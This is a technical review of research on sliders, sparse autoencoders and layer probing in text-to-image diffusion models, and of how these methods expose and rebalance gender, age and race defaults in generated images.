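Sliders can reveal abilities that a model's ordinary images don't show. Gandikota and colleagues trained a slider towards "realistic hands, five fingers" and away from "poorly drawn hands". Raters found distorted hands in 62 percent of 150 ordinary images from Stable Diffusion XL, but in 22 percent of 150 images made with the slider from the same prompts and seeds. The training used only the model's own predictions, so the model must already have contained much of what it needed to draw better hands.

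Sliders trained on pairs of pictures are weaker evidence of what a model had already learned, because the pictures add information from outside the model. From pairs showing small and large eyes, the team made a slider that enlarged the average eye area 2.75 times. They also copied controls from StyleGAN, such as one for the width of the left side of the face. The diffusion model may have learned some of these changes from the pairs.

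Like a gender direction in h-space, a gender slider shows what the model can draw, but not how often it does so unprompted. This is because the default is in the first term of the training formula, the prediction for "doctor", which the formula leaves unchanged. The slider learns the bracketed term, which only compares the predictions for "female doctor" and "male doctor".

The strength needed to overcome a default could still indicate how strong the default is, as it could in steering. Suppose each unit of strength multiplies the odds that an image shows a woman by 3. If 10 percent of the images for a profession show women, the odds are 1 to 9, and a strength of 2 produces an even split. If only 1 percent do, an even split takes a strength of about 4.2. This could help rank professions for which the model almost never draws women, but it would require generating and counting images at several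 strengths, and checking that a unit of strength has the same effect in each profession.

### SliderSpace finds directions from the images

Concept Sliders need someone to name the attribute. Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, look for attributes automatically, starting from a single prompt:

1. Generate about 5,000 images from the prompt with different seeds, and save the model's estimate of the finished image at each step.
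2. Convert these estimates to CLIP vectors and calculate their principal components v_i.
3. Train one slider for each direction, so that the change it causes in the CLIP vector, Δφ_i, points the same way as v_i.

The training minimises

L = Σ (1 − cos(Δφ_i, v_i))

The principal components are at right angles to each other, which makes it less likely that two sliders will learn the same change. Finding 64 directions takes under two hours on one GPU. The team mostly used SDXL-DMD, a version of Stable Diffusion XL distilled to generate images in four denoising steps. Such fast versions tend to produce very similar images from different seeds, a problem called mode collapse.

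Gandikota and colleagues tested the sliders by switching on three at random for each image and showing people grids of the results next to grids from other methods. People judged the SliderSpace grid more diverse in 72 percent of comparisons with the unmodified fast model, 65 percent with the full Stable Diffusion XL, and 62.5 percent with the fast model when a language model varied the prompts.

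For art, the team compared images made with 64 automatically found directions to images made from the names of 4,388 artists, a list enthusiasts had compiled by hand. People found the two sets about equally diverse. Images from ten SliderSpace directions matched the range of the artist collection as closely as images from 64 Concept Sliders made from prompts written by a language model. On 30,000 ordinary captions, a general set of sliders improved the fast model's FID from 15.5 to 12.1, close to the full model's 11.7.

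These results concern the variety the sliders can produce. Switching sliders on at random deliberately changes the mix of images, so that mix doesn't show the model's defaults.

The directions also have no names, so Gandikota and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet label them from pairs of images. They note that its labels aren't always accurate. It labeled one direction for "scientist" as "Black Lab Technician", although the pictures didn't clearly show a technician rather than a scientist. That label may reflect an association in the language model rather than the image model.

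### Attributes that the images never vary

Like principal component analysis in h-space, SliderSpace is limited as an audit tool because it is most likely to miss an attribute where the default is strongest. If 1 percent of the plumbers are women, gender contributes about one twenty-fifth as much variance as it would with equal shares, so it could easily fall outside the few dozen directions that the method keeps. The 5,000 images would still include about 50 women, and counting them would estimate the share of women to within about 0.3 percentage points.

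If SliderSpace finds a direction for one prompt but not for another, the missing direction could be a clue to a default assumption. For example, if it found a gender direction for "a person" but none for "a plumber", the model might have a strong default gender for plumbers. But CLIP may also have failed to register the difference, for instance if helmets and overalls dominated the pictures.

When a model's pictures are too similar, Gandikota and colleagues suggest taking images from a less compressed model or having a language model expand the prompts. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses diverse prompts and 50,000 images to train SliderSpace sliders for FLUX.1-schnell. More varied images help find more directions, but if the expanded prompts name women and men, gender appears among those directions even if the model doesn't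 vary it unprompted.

*ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) criticises SliderSpace for relying on CLIP, which may miss distinctions that the image model makes. Its method takes two images from the same prompt, adds noise to the first, and calculates how the embedding of the concept word would have to change to move the model's prediction towards the second. It repeats this for 10,000 pairs and extracts the main directions of these changes.

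To support their criticism, they moved in equal steps between pairs of prompts such as "Person" and "Old person" and measured the path of the images in CLIP's space. The path was far from straight, but it may have been jittery rather than curved. The average cosine between successive steps was −0.47, close to the value of about −0.5 that randomly scattered points would give.

ELROND's practical results are more convincing. For the prompt about a person, adding its directions to the fast model, SDXL-DMD, brought the images closer to those of the full model. The FID was 38.9, compared with 41.5 for SliderSpace and 86.9 without any directions. Using directions taken from the full model lowered it further, to 33.6. The fast model can evidently still draw many kinds of people that it rarely draws without added directions. But ELROND also starts from generated images, so if every generated plumber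 is a man, no pair of images differs in gender.

Allada and Yanardag (2026), in *RankT2I*, avoid this limit by having a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, list hundreds of candidate attributes. An image-editing model then applies each one to a few pictures. Allada and Yanardag score how editable an attribute t is by

[CLIP(edited, t) − CLIP(original, t)] × CLIP(edited, original)

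averaged over the pictures. The first part measures how much the edit adds the attribute, and the second how much of the original picture remains. "Female" could be on the list even if none of the original plumbers were women. Finding 100 attributes took 43 minutes with older diffusion models, compared with 392 minutes for SliderSpace.

The editability score could also point to a default. If all the plumbers in the original images are men, an edit to "male" adds almost nothing and scores near zero, while an edit to "female" can score well. But a low score can also mean that the editing model is unable to make the change. The method can only find attributes that the vision-language model proposes.

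### Sliders without training, and sliders for transformers

*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, November 2025) showed that the basic slider formula works without any training. At each step after an initial phase, the program runs the original model three times, once with the neutral prompt and once with each of the two opposites, and combines the predictions directly. This is useful for an audit because any side effect comes from the model's own predictions and not from newly trained weights.

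On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with ten concepts, FreeSliders changed the rest of the picture less than Concept Sliders did (0.018 against 0.062 on a perceptual distance). It also covered a slightly wider range of each concept, but the reported uncertainties overlap. FreeSliders took 9.5 seconds per image and Concept Sliders took 6.5, but each Concept Slider first took 22 minutes to train, so it is faster overall only after about 440 images. In music models, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) got better results than either method by steering activations in a few layers (*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*).

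Ezra and colleagues also found that equal steps in a slider's strength don't change the picture equally, and that the strength at which a slider stops having further effect depends on the concept. An age slider might skip several decades in one step and then change almost nothing in the next. This complicates ranking defaults by the strength needed to overcome them. If it takes a higher setting to make half the pilots women than to make half the construction workers women, the reason may just be that the slider has a weaker effect on pilots.

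Sliders have been easier to carry over to transformers than h-space edits because LoRA doesn't depend on a U-Net's bottleneck. *Measured Sliders* (2026) trains rank-4 sliders for FLUX.1-dev using measurements of the image, such as brightness and contrast, instead of opposite prompts. *FlowSlider* (2026) needs no training and works on FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

Other sliders control models that edit an existing picture according to an instruction. *SliderEdit* (2025) does this for FLUX-Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit. *UniSlider* (2026) explains that its training teaches the added weights to cancel the edit, so a negative setting exaggerates it. Retraining SliderEdit for the newer FLUX.2-Klein-4B took about an hour and added 3.9 million parameters. *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext* (2026) describes a single direction that turns the lights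 in a scene on or off, depending on its sign. Because these sliders start from a finished picture, their side effects show which features an editing model links, not which defaults a text-to-image model uses when a prompt doesn't describe a doctor's appearance.

*Text Slider* (2025) puts the added weights in the CLIP text encoders instead of the denoiser. The same slider then works in Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-schnell without retraining, because all three use CLIP. This could help separate entanglement in the text encoder from entanglement in the rest of the model. If an age slider changed people's gender in one of these models but not in another, the shared encoder alone couldn't explain the difference.

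## Sparse features that carry gender, age and race

Concept sliders and bottleneck vectors usually change many numbers at once, so it is hard to tell which part of the change makes a doctor female and which part makes her younger. In *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) introduce DiffLens, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, each meant to have one meaning. DiffLens then changes only the features linked to gender, age or race.

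### Why one neuron can respond to several concepts

Each number in an activation is the output of one neuron. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. These directions overlap, but they interfere little with each other if each image involves only a few of the concepts.

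Neurons don't always mix concepts badly, though. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. That finding may not apply to DiffLens, which works on the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder compares an activation h with thousands of learned patterns and keeps only the k best matches. The decoder then tries to rebuild h from those matches:

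s = TopK(W_enc(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec s + b

Here s lists the strengths of all the features, most of them zero, and b is a learned offset. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature adds to the activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Some versions add a penalty λ Σ|s_i| to the loss instead of fixing k. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero but also tends to shrink the rest.

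Suppose an activation has two neurons, the autoencoder has three features, k is 1 and b is zero. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, and the activation is h = (1.3, 1.6). All the numbers are invented.

| Feature | Direction | Match with h | Strength after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short hair | (1, 0) | 1.30 | 0 |
| Glasses | (0, 1) | 1.60 | 0 |
| Moustache | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.06 | 2.06 |

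The first neuron responds to short hair and moustaches, and the second to glasses and moustaches, so neither neuron alone identifies a moustache. The autoencoder represents the activation with one feature. Its reconstruction is 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (1.24, 1.65), and the loss is about 0.006.

Training the autoencoder doesn't label its features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as linear probes without known labels and cautions that their features may not form a complete list.

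### DiffLens step by step

Shi and colleagues tested two models: P2, which generates faces without a prompt, and Stable Diffusion. The method has five steps:

1. Generate images and save the bottleneck activations, using 35,000 images for P2 and 100,000 for Stable Diffusion.
2. Train one autoencoder per model for all denoising steps. The one for Stable Diffusion has 5,120 features.
3. Train a simple classifier to recognise gender, age or race from the activations.
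4. Score every feature by its effect on the classifier's output, and select the highest-scoring ones (30 in the main gender test).
5. While the model generates new images, multiply the strengths of the selected features by a factor β.

The score of feature i for an image x is

S(s_i; x) = (s_i − s_i′) ∫₀¹ ∂F(s′ + α(s − s′))/∂s_i dα

F is the classifier's probability for a group, such as "male", and s′ is a baseline, such as all zeros. The integral averages the feature's influence on F as all features move from the baseline to their actual strengths. If moving them raises the probability of "male" from 0.5 to 0.9, the scores of all the features add up to 0.4. The method sums each feature's scores over 1,000 images and all denoising steps.

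To balance an attribute, DiffLens chooses each group equally often and strengthens that group's features. The table shows the fairness discrepancy (FD) before and after. The figures for Stable Diffusion are averages over doctors, firefighters, nurses and receptionists, with 500 images each.

| Attribute | P2, before | P2, after | Stable Diffusion, before | Stable Diffusion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
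| Gender (2 groups) | 0.226 | 0.002 | 0.564 | 0.046 |
| Age (3 groups) | 0.592 | 0.401 | 0.752 | 0.049 |
| Race (4 groups) | 0.718 | 0.447 | 0.558 | 0.401 |

For gender in Stable Diffusion, this is like going from a 90–10 split to about 53–47. Among the baselines, only fine-tuning the whole model came close, at 0.050. Li and colleagues' bottleneck vectors left an FD of 0.305 for gender but nearly matched DiffLens for age, at 0.052.

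Shi and colleagues tested the two main components of DiffLens separately in an experiment on gender in P2. They edited either neurons or sparse features, and chose them either by how active they were or by their attribution score.

| What they edited | FD | FID | Similarity to the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.226 | 33.4 | – |
| Most active neurons | 0.190 | 34.3 | 0.81 |
| Most active sparse features | 0.303 | 32.7 | 0.94 |
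| Neurons with the highest scores | 0.072 | 41.7 | 0.86 |
| Sparse features with the highest scores | 0.002 | 31.9 | 0.95 |

Most of the improvement in balance comes from choosing by score, while using sparse features mainly helps preserve the rest of the picture. Editing the most active sparse features made the balance worse, so a feature's activity doesn't reliably predict its effect on gender.

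### Why race was harder

If one group dominates and the other three have equal shares, an FD of 0.558 means the dominant group makes up 73 percent of the images, and 0.401 means 60 percent. DiffLens therefore left much of the racial skew in Stable Diffusion. Li and colleagues' vectors lowered the FD to 0.175, and fine-tuning lowered it to 0.198.

Shi and colleagues suggest that race is difficult to label and that the data may be unbalanced. Labelling errors can't be the whole explanation, because other methods did much better in the same test. Another possible reason is that DiffLens multiplies the strengths of features. If no feature associated with Black people is active, multiplication can't activate one, whereas a bottleneck vector adds the same amount to every activation. Scaling may therefore work worst when the model's default activates no features associated with other groups.

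The scaling factors are consistent with this explanation. Gender needed a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5, while the features for Black people needed a factor of 5. DiffLens also has a version that adds a fixed amount to each chosen feature. Testing that version on race would show whether scaling was the problem.

### Features in the text encoder

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder*, trained their autoencoder on the CLIP text encoder instead of the denoiser. The training texts were 257,478 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 occupations. For each occupation, they subtracted the average feature strengths for women from those for men. Their method, SAE Debias, shifts the vector for the job word slightly against this difference before the denoiser receives it. For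 an occupation outside the list, it mixes the 28 differences according to how similar each is to the new word's features.

They generated ten images for each of 83 professions and measured the average share of the more common gender.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.2% | 83.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 94.0% | 88.0% |

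With ten images per profession, even a perfectly balanced model would average about 62 percent. The change was 14 of 830 images in version 1.4 and four in version 2.1, so chance could explain the results for these older models. The change in XL was 50 images, which is too large to attribute to chance. But the edit also made XL draw the wrong gender in about 1 percent of images from prompts that specified a gender, up from none, and lowered its score on a standard measure of image quality and variety from 13.8 to 10.3.

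The effect may be small partly because the formula appears to push every occupation in the same direction. Shifting against "male minus female" should produce more women among plumbers, but also among nurses, who are mostly women already.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from gender. As a comparison, the team replaced the difference between men and women with the average of the two, which mostly represents the occupation. In version 1.5, this lowered the share slightly further, to 81.5 percent.

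If such an edit works, it shows that gender information in the text embedding influences the image, but not that the model stores the association only in the encoder. DiffLens nearly balanced gender without changing the encoder. The weak results of SAE Debias don't rule out the encoder as a source of bias either, because retraining it in *LightFair* had a much larger effect. *LightFair* also compared the bias in the embeddings with the bias in the images, and concluded that the encoder introduces a bias that the denoiser amplifies. Lee and Kim give a similar account for gender and age, and attribute the amplification to guidance and unbalanced training data.

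### When concepts appear during denoising

DiffLens uses the same autoencoder and the same scaling at every denoising step, so it can't show when the model determines an attribute. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled each feature automatically by checking which objects in finished images overlapped with the areas where it was active.

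The team then used the features to predict where each object in the prompt would appear. At the first step, when the model's own estimate of the image shows nothing recognisable, predictions from the bottleneck matched the objects' final outlines only roughly, with an average IoU of about 0.26. For comparison, marking the whole picture as the object scored about 0.2 in the earlier tests of attention maps, though on different images. Accuracy rose until the middle of the process and then levelled off.

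Editing the features gave more direct evidence of timing. The team tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, and to change the style of whole pictures.

| Stage | Moving an object | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Works, with a strong edit | Changes the composition instead |
| Middle | Fails | Works |
| Final | Fails | Changes only fine texture |

In one example, strengthening the book feature in the middle stage turned a teacup into a book but left the original book where it was. The composition was fixed by then, but an object's identity could still change. A person's gender might also be changeable after the person's position is fixed, but the experiments didn't cover gender.

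*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) later found a similar pattern in FLUX.1-schnell, a transformer that makes an image in four steps. It traced which earlier features contribute to later ones. Features and inputs on the text side supplied 89.9 percent of the measured influence at the first step and 5.4 percent at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72 percent of images, while suppressing them during the last two never removed it. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the text side still supplied about 36 percent of the influence at the last step.

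A feature can therefore be easy to detect late in generation, when changing it no longer has much effect. The classifiers in DiffLens also became more accurate as the image became clearer, but the person's gender may have been determined earlier.

### Looking for what the model rarely draws

Methods based on variance tend to miss an attribute when the default is strong. Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, look for rare features instead. They generate many images from one prompt, train an autoencoder on the activations and score each feature i by

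score_i = d_i × (1 − ν_i)

where ν_i is the share of images in which the feature is active, and d_i is how much CLIP's average vector for those images, weighted by the feature's strength, differs from the average for all the images. The method rescales both to run from 0 to 1. A feature with d = 0.8 and ν = 0.05 scores 0.76, while an equally distinctive feature with ν = 0.6 scores 0.32. The distinctiveness term is there to filter out features that are rare only because they are noise.

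In Stable Diffusion XL, the method found features for female doctors, doctors in framed portraits and doctors with a medical chart behind them. Across a set of professions, two vision-language models classified 19 percent of XL's images as containing the attributes it found. In a separate test with Stable Diffusion 1.4, 25 people counted how many images in grids of ten showed each of six such attributes per profession. On average, each attribute appeared in 0.7 of ten images for CEOs, 1.2 for doctors and 2.6 for sheriffs.

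Unlike an ordinary audit, the method can find an attribute such as "framed portrait" without anyone suggesting it in advance. But like SliderSpace and ELROND, it can't find an attribute that never appears in the generated images. Finding out how rare an attribute is still requires counting.

The team also applied the method to FLUX.1-schnell with the prompt "a photo of a doctor". They found features for female doctors with curly or afro-textured hair, and for doctors wearing masks. More of the high-scoring features were hard to interpret than in the U-Nets, possibly because the chosen layer wasn't the most suitable.

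### Names, split concepts and lost information

A person or another model has to name each feature. Shi and colleagues examined their features by hand and found ones for short hair, moustaches and a side pose, while Sreelatha and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write the descriptions. Automatic judgements can be unreliable. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2024) used GPT-4o to judge how specific features were at different layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. GPT-4o rated 25 percent of the bottleneck features as fine-grained, compared with 47 percent in a later layer, but its answers were noisy and very sensitive to the instructions.

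Testing what a feature does partly addresses this problem. If strengthening a "moustache" feature adds moustaches, the name is at least useful. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that an interpretable feature may still fail to control the image. They trained 150 autoencoders on two transformers and selected features by matching a written request, such as "red dress", to the image patches that activated each feature most. Even when they chose the best strength separately for every case, a single sparse feature, though easier to inspect, achieved at most 86 percent of the improvement from a dense direction calculated from paired source and target images.

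A sparse autoencoder may also split one concept across several features. DiffLens treats gender as a combination of features for things like hair and facial hair, some of which also affect other attributes. The side pose feature was linked to both gender and age because it often appeared in pictures of older men. This splitting can show which visible traits the model ties to gender, but it complicates counting. If 12 percent of doctor images show women, and these are spread evenly over three features, each feature is active in only 4 percent of the images, so counting any one feature underestimates the share of women. Sreelatha and colleagues use only the coarsest level of their autoencoder because finer levels often break one concept into many parts.

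Reconstruction loses information too. In Stable Diffusion, the DiffLens autoencoder sometimes failed to preserve backgrounds. To avoid damaging the picture, DiffLens adds only the change in the selected features to the original activation:

h_new = h + W_dec(s_new − s)

In the moustache example, scaling the feature by 1.5 adds 1.03 × (0.6, 0.8) to h and leaves the small reconstruction error in place. Keeping this error protects the image but can't reveal a default in information the autoencoder failed to capture. A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful features. In P2, raising k from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction but made the gender balance slightly worse (FD rose from 0.002 to 0.008). Xu and colleagues found that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while leaving much of its dictionary unused.

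### A feature that changes gender may not have set it

A feature that can change a person's gender in an image may not be what causes the model's default gender, as with edits to cross-attention. The DiffLens autoencoder for Stable Diffusion learned from prompts that named a gender, age group or race, so its features describe how the model draws women when the prompt asks for them.

Mazur and colleagues ran colour experiments on FLUX, which often draws "a white stop sign" in red. This is a failure to follow the prompt, which names the colour, but the likely cause is the association that makes stop signs red by default. One feature on the image side is active wherever the picture is red. The team traced its inputs and found that features for the words "stop sign" increased its activation, while features for "white" reduced it. They then suppressed different sets of features in 30 images for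 each of eight prompts.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| The red feature | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| The red feature and three often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| The red feature and three of its traced sources | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The red feature controls the colour, but suppressing it alone leaves much of the default in place, because part of the association comes from earlier text features. Tracing those sources didn't give a significantly higher success rate than choosing features that were often active together, though it destroyed fewer objects. Sometimes the colour and the object were too closely linked to separate. For example, with the prompt "a blue strawberry on a white plate", suppressing the traced features destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images.

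Removing one concept also doesn't automatically produce its alternative. When the team suppressed the features for "dog", the dog disappeared from 29 of 36 images, but a cat appeared in only one. Reversing a text feature that inhibited cats, while suppressing the dog features less strongly, produced a cat in 36 percent of images. Suppressing "male" features might likewise damage a picture of a doctor without producing a woman.

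The test suggested earlier for attention heads would also work here. A researcher could trace the features that make the person male when the prompt is "a photo of a doctor", and check whether suppressing them lowers the share of men in the images more than suppressing equally active features chosen at random.

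## Where in the network the unspecified attribute is decided

Researchers have changed the gender of generated people by editing the text encoder, the cross-attention matrices, the bottleneck and sparse features. Since edits in all these places can work, a successful edit doesn't show where a default comes from. Several studies from 2026 look for the source more directly and give different answers. They disagree partly because "decided" can refer to why one seed gives a male doctor and another a female one, or to why most seeds give a man.

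A toy model separates the effect of the starting noise from that of the prompt. Suppose the noise gives each image a gender score n, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the prompt adds a fixed push c = 1.28 towards men. The image shows a man whenever n + c is above zero, which happens for 90 percent of seeds. The noise determines which images show women, but the push causes the imbalance, because the split would be even without it.

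Each of the main candidates predicts a different experimental result.

| Candidate | Possible role | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Text encoder | Gives "doctor" a male-leaning embedding | The share of men falls when a neutral embedding replaces the original |
| Starting noise | Makes some seeds suit women better | The same noise tends to give the same gender under different prompts |
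| Cross-attention | Turns "doctor" into male features | The share falls when someone removes its gender signal and leaves the encoder alone |
| Self-attention | Spreads early hints of gender across the picture | Swapping its output between a male and a female image from the same prompt swaps their gender |
| A few transformer layers | Carry most of the gender signal | The same change in other layers has little effect |

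The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) also lists the image-compressing autoencoder as a possible source of bias. The autoencoder is a less likely source of a gender default, because its decoder only converts the denoiser's output into pixels, and the denoiser has already formed the person by then.

### What the starting noise contributes

In *Rethinking Training for De-biasing Text-to-Image Generation*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether the starting points that produce the rarer gender are similar to each other. They generated images from prompts such as "A photo of a female CEO", added noise to turn them back into starting points, and denoised those with "A photo of a CEO". The rarer gender appeared more often than with fresh noise. They conclude that the starting points for the rarer gender cluster in certain regions.

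The test may overstate this effect. Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule leaves about 7 percent of the image's original strength at the highest noise level, so a faint trace of the first woman could help the model reproduce her.

The same team changed how strongly the model follows the text. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3, weaker guidance lowered the share of the more common gender, as the theory of guidance suggests. Adding random noise to the text embedding in the early steps also made the images more varied in gender and race. Both changes made the images match their prompts less well. The starting noise came from the same distribution throughout, so the shares must have changed because the text had less influence, which corresponds to a smaller push c in the toy model.

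Other experiments measure when the outcome becomes fixed. *Critical windows* (2024) took 200 portraits of laboratory technicians generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, added noise to each, and had the model denoise them again. The new person had the original gender more than 80 percent of the time when noise was added up to step 80, but only about 50 percent of the time when it was added up to step 84. In this example, gender became fixed within a narrow range of noise levels.

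Khilar (2026) used a more direct test in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, on models that draw small pictures of animals and vehicles without a prompt. Khilar paused 320 images at 12 noise levels and restarted each one 12 times per level with different random noise. An outcome counted as settled at a given level if at least 11 of the 12 restarts matched the original image's outcome at that level and at every lower one. The choice between a vehicle and an animal was settled at about twice the noise level at which the choice of animal was settled.

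Khilar also tried a less compute-intensive method, which trains a classifier on noisy images and finds the noise level at which its scores for two classes separate. This put the decisions in roughly the right order but couldn't establish the noise level at which each one happened, because rescaling the scores changed the estimated level by a median factor of 4.5. A coarse 256-step sampler also roughly doubled the imbalance between classes compared with a finer sampler using the same network, so some of a model's skew may not come from its weights.

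### Probing every layer for an implicit choice

Zaleska and colleagues argue that self-attention turns the random noise into a particular gender. Most earlier attempts to locate concepts inside these models put the attribute into the prompt, which could hide what happens when the prompt leaves it open. Their method avoids this:

1. Generate images from open prompts such as "a photo of a person", and save the activations after every attention layer at every step.
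2. Average each layer's activations over all image positions, to get one vector per layer and step.
3. Label the finished images with CLIP, for example as showing a man or a woman.
4. Train a linear probe for each layer and step to predict the label from the vector.
5. Rank the layers by how accurate their probes are.

The method uses about 3,000 images, and training the probes takes around 14 minutes on a computer with 288 processor cores. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, probes worked best near the middle of the U-Net, and probes on self-attention were generally more accurate than those on cross-attention.

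Zaleska and colleagues argue that the difference arises because cross-attention has no gender information to pass on when the prompt doesn't mention gender. The starting noise may suggest a hairstyle in one part of the picture and lipstick in another, and self-attention combines such hints into one consistent person.

To test this, they used the probes for steering. A probe's weights w form a direction that separates the two groups, and the method adds it to the activations H:

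H′ = H + α · w / ‖w‖

For gender, they steered four self-attention layers, one at the bottleneck and three soon after it, with a strength α of 10 in either direction. They started after the first 15 steps because the probes were less accurate during those steps. They compared this with steering after cross-attention in the same blocks.

The results cover the same four occupations as Shi and colleagues' DiffLens test, two of which default to men and two to women. Each prompt gets its own fairness discrepancy (FD) score before averaging, so the opposite defaults don't cancel out.

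| Attribute | Unedited | Steering after cross-attention | Steering after self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 (10/90) | 0.365 (24/76) | 0.085 (44/56) |
| Age, 3 groups | 0.752 (95%) | 0.612 (83%) | 0.273 (56%) |
| Race, 4 groups | 0.558 (73%) | 0.428 (62%) | 0.298 (51%) |

The brackets show the approximate share each score corresponds to. For age and race, this is the share of the largest group if the others are equal. Steering after self-attention worked much better for gender and age, and moderately better for race. Its image quality was similar for gender and age, but slightly worse for race.

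The remaining gender skew may be partly random, because the program chooses "woman" or "man" once for a whole batch of images. With batches of ten, for example, even perfect steering would give an average FD of about 0.08 over 500 images. This randomness can't explain the much larger score for cross-attention.

For age, the open prompts produced too few old people to train the probes on, so the team added explicit prompts such as "a person with gray hair". A strong default leaves a probe with few examples of the alternative, which is also a problem for methods that look for variation.

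### Why cross-attention scored worse

In each block of Stable Diffusion's U-Net, self-attention and cross-attention add their outputs to the same running vector at each image position. Adding the same gender vector after either one gives the rest of the network almost the same sum. The large difference in FD therefore probably reflects the quality of the directions the probes found more than where the team added them.

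Probes on cross-attention can miss the prompt's influence on an unspecified attribute such as gender. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a prompt's keys and values are the same for every seed, so the output of cross-attention can differ between two images from that prompt only because their positions give different weights to the same words. If the value of "doctor" pushes towards men, it does so in every image, including those that end up showing women. A probe detects only differences between the male and female images, so it misses this shared push.

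In the toy model, a probe that reads n predicts every person's gender correctly, while a probe that reads c gets no information about gender, because c is always 1.28. But removing c would make men and women equally common, whereas giving every image a new n would leave the share of men at 90 percent. The probing results therefore support the idea that self-attention carries the outcome for each image, but they don't show that it causes the default.

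A simple test would be to take the vector that worked after self-attention and add it after cross-attention in the same blocks. If gender FD fell to about 0.085 there too, the earlier result came from the direction rather than the type of layer.

Fine-tuning gave mixed results. Zaleska and colleagues generated images from prompts that specified an attribute, such as "a face of a young doctor", then trained selected layers to produce those images from "a face of a doctor".

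| Attribute | Unedited | Fine-tuning cross-attention | Fine-tuning self-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.564 | 0.535 | 0.463 |
| Age | 0.752 | 0.681 | 0.770 |
| Race | 0.558 | 0.449 | 0.524 |

Fine-tuning self-attention helped more than fine-tuning cross-attention for gender but less for race, and it made the age skew slightly worse than in the unedited model. However, the labels on these two sets of results may be swapped. The paper's main comparison lists the cross-attention figures as the result of its own fine-tuning method, but according to the supplement, that method trains mostly the same self-attention layers that the steering uses. If the labels were swapped, self-attention did worse for gender and better for age and race. Either way, neither type of layer was better for all three attributes.

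### What a probe can show

A probe can show that a layer contains information about an attribute, but the model may not use that information. Suppose one number in a layer is positive for men and negative for women, and every later layer multiplies it by zero. A probe on that number would be perfectly accurate, but changing the number would have no effect on the picture. Steering helps rule this out by showing that later layers respond to the direction. However, they might be responding to a large artificial shift along a direction that normally has little effect.

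The probe's low accuracy in the first 15 steps is only weak evidence that the person's gender is determined later. If the sampler adds no fresh noise, the prompt and the starting noise determine the whole picture before the first step, including the person's gender, even if no linear probe can detect it in the noise. Averaging over all image positions can also hide a signal that appears in only one part of the picture.

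### Steering the choice of a US president

Zaleska and colleagues also tested an attribute unrelated to demographic balance. For "a photo of the USA president", Stable Diffusion XL usually draws Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. The researchers trained probes to distinguish Obama from the others, picked the 20 of the model's 70 self-attention layers where the probes were most accurate, and used those layers to steer 100 images towards Obama.

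| Layers steered | Images showing Obama | Similarity to the original images |
|---|---|---|
| 20 with the best probes | 83% | 0.893 |
| 20 chosen at random | 51% | 0.932 |
| All 70 | 91% | 0.779 |

Steering the layers with the best probes worked clearly better than steering random layers, and it damaged the picture less than steering every layer. Probe accuracy is therefore a useful guide to where steering will work. Steering random layers kept the pictures most similar to the originals, probably because it changed fewer of them. Some of the originals presumably showed Obama already, which would raise all three success rates.

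The 51 percent success rate for random layers also suggests that the attribute isn't decided only in the best 20 layers. The test didn't include cross-attention layers, so it can't show which type of layer matters more.

In FLUX.1-dev, steering ten selected layers raised the share of women from 61 to 98 percent, or the share of men from 39 to 95 percent. So the method also works in a transformer, but because the model uses joint attention, this result can't separate the role of self-attention from that of cross-attention either.

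### Do implicit and explicit choices use different mechanisms?

Zaleska and colleagues claim that a model sets an unspecified gender through a different mechanism from the one it uses when the prompt names a gender. To test this, they took images of men generated from "a photo of a person" and from "a photo of a man", and trained probes to predict from the activations which prompt had been used. They did the same for seven other attributes. Test accuracy ranged from 57 percent for "a sad person" to 89 percent for "a younger person", compared with 50 percent for guessing. It was 62 percent for men and 71 percent for women.

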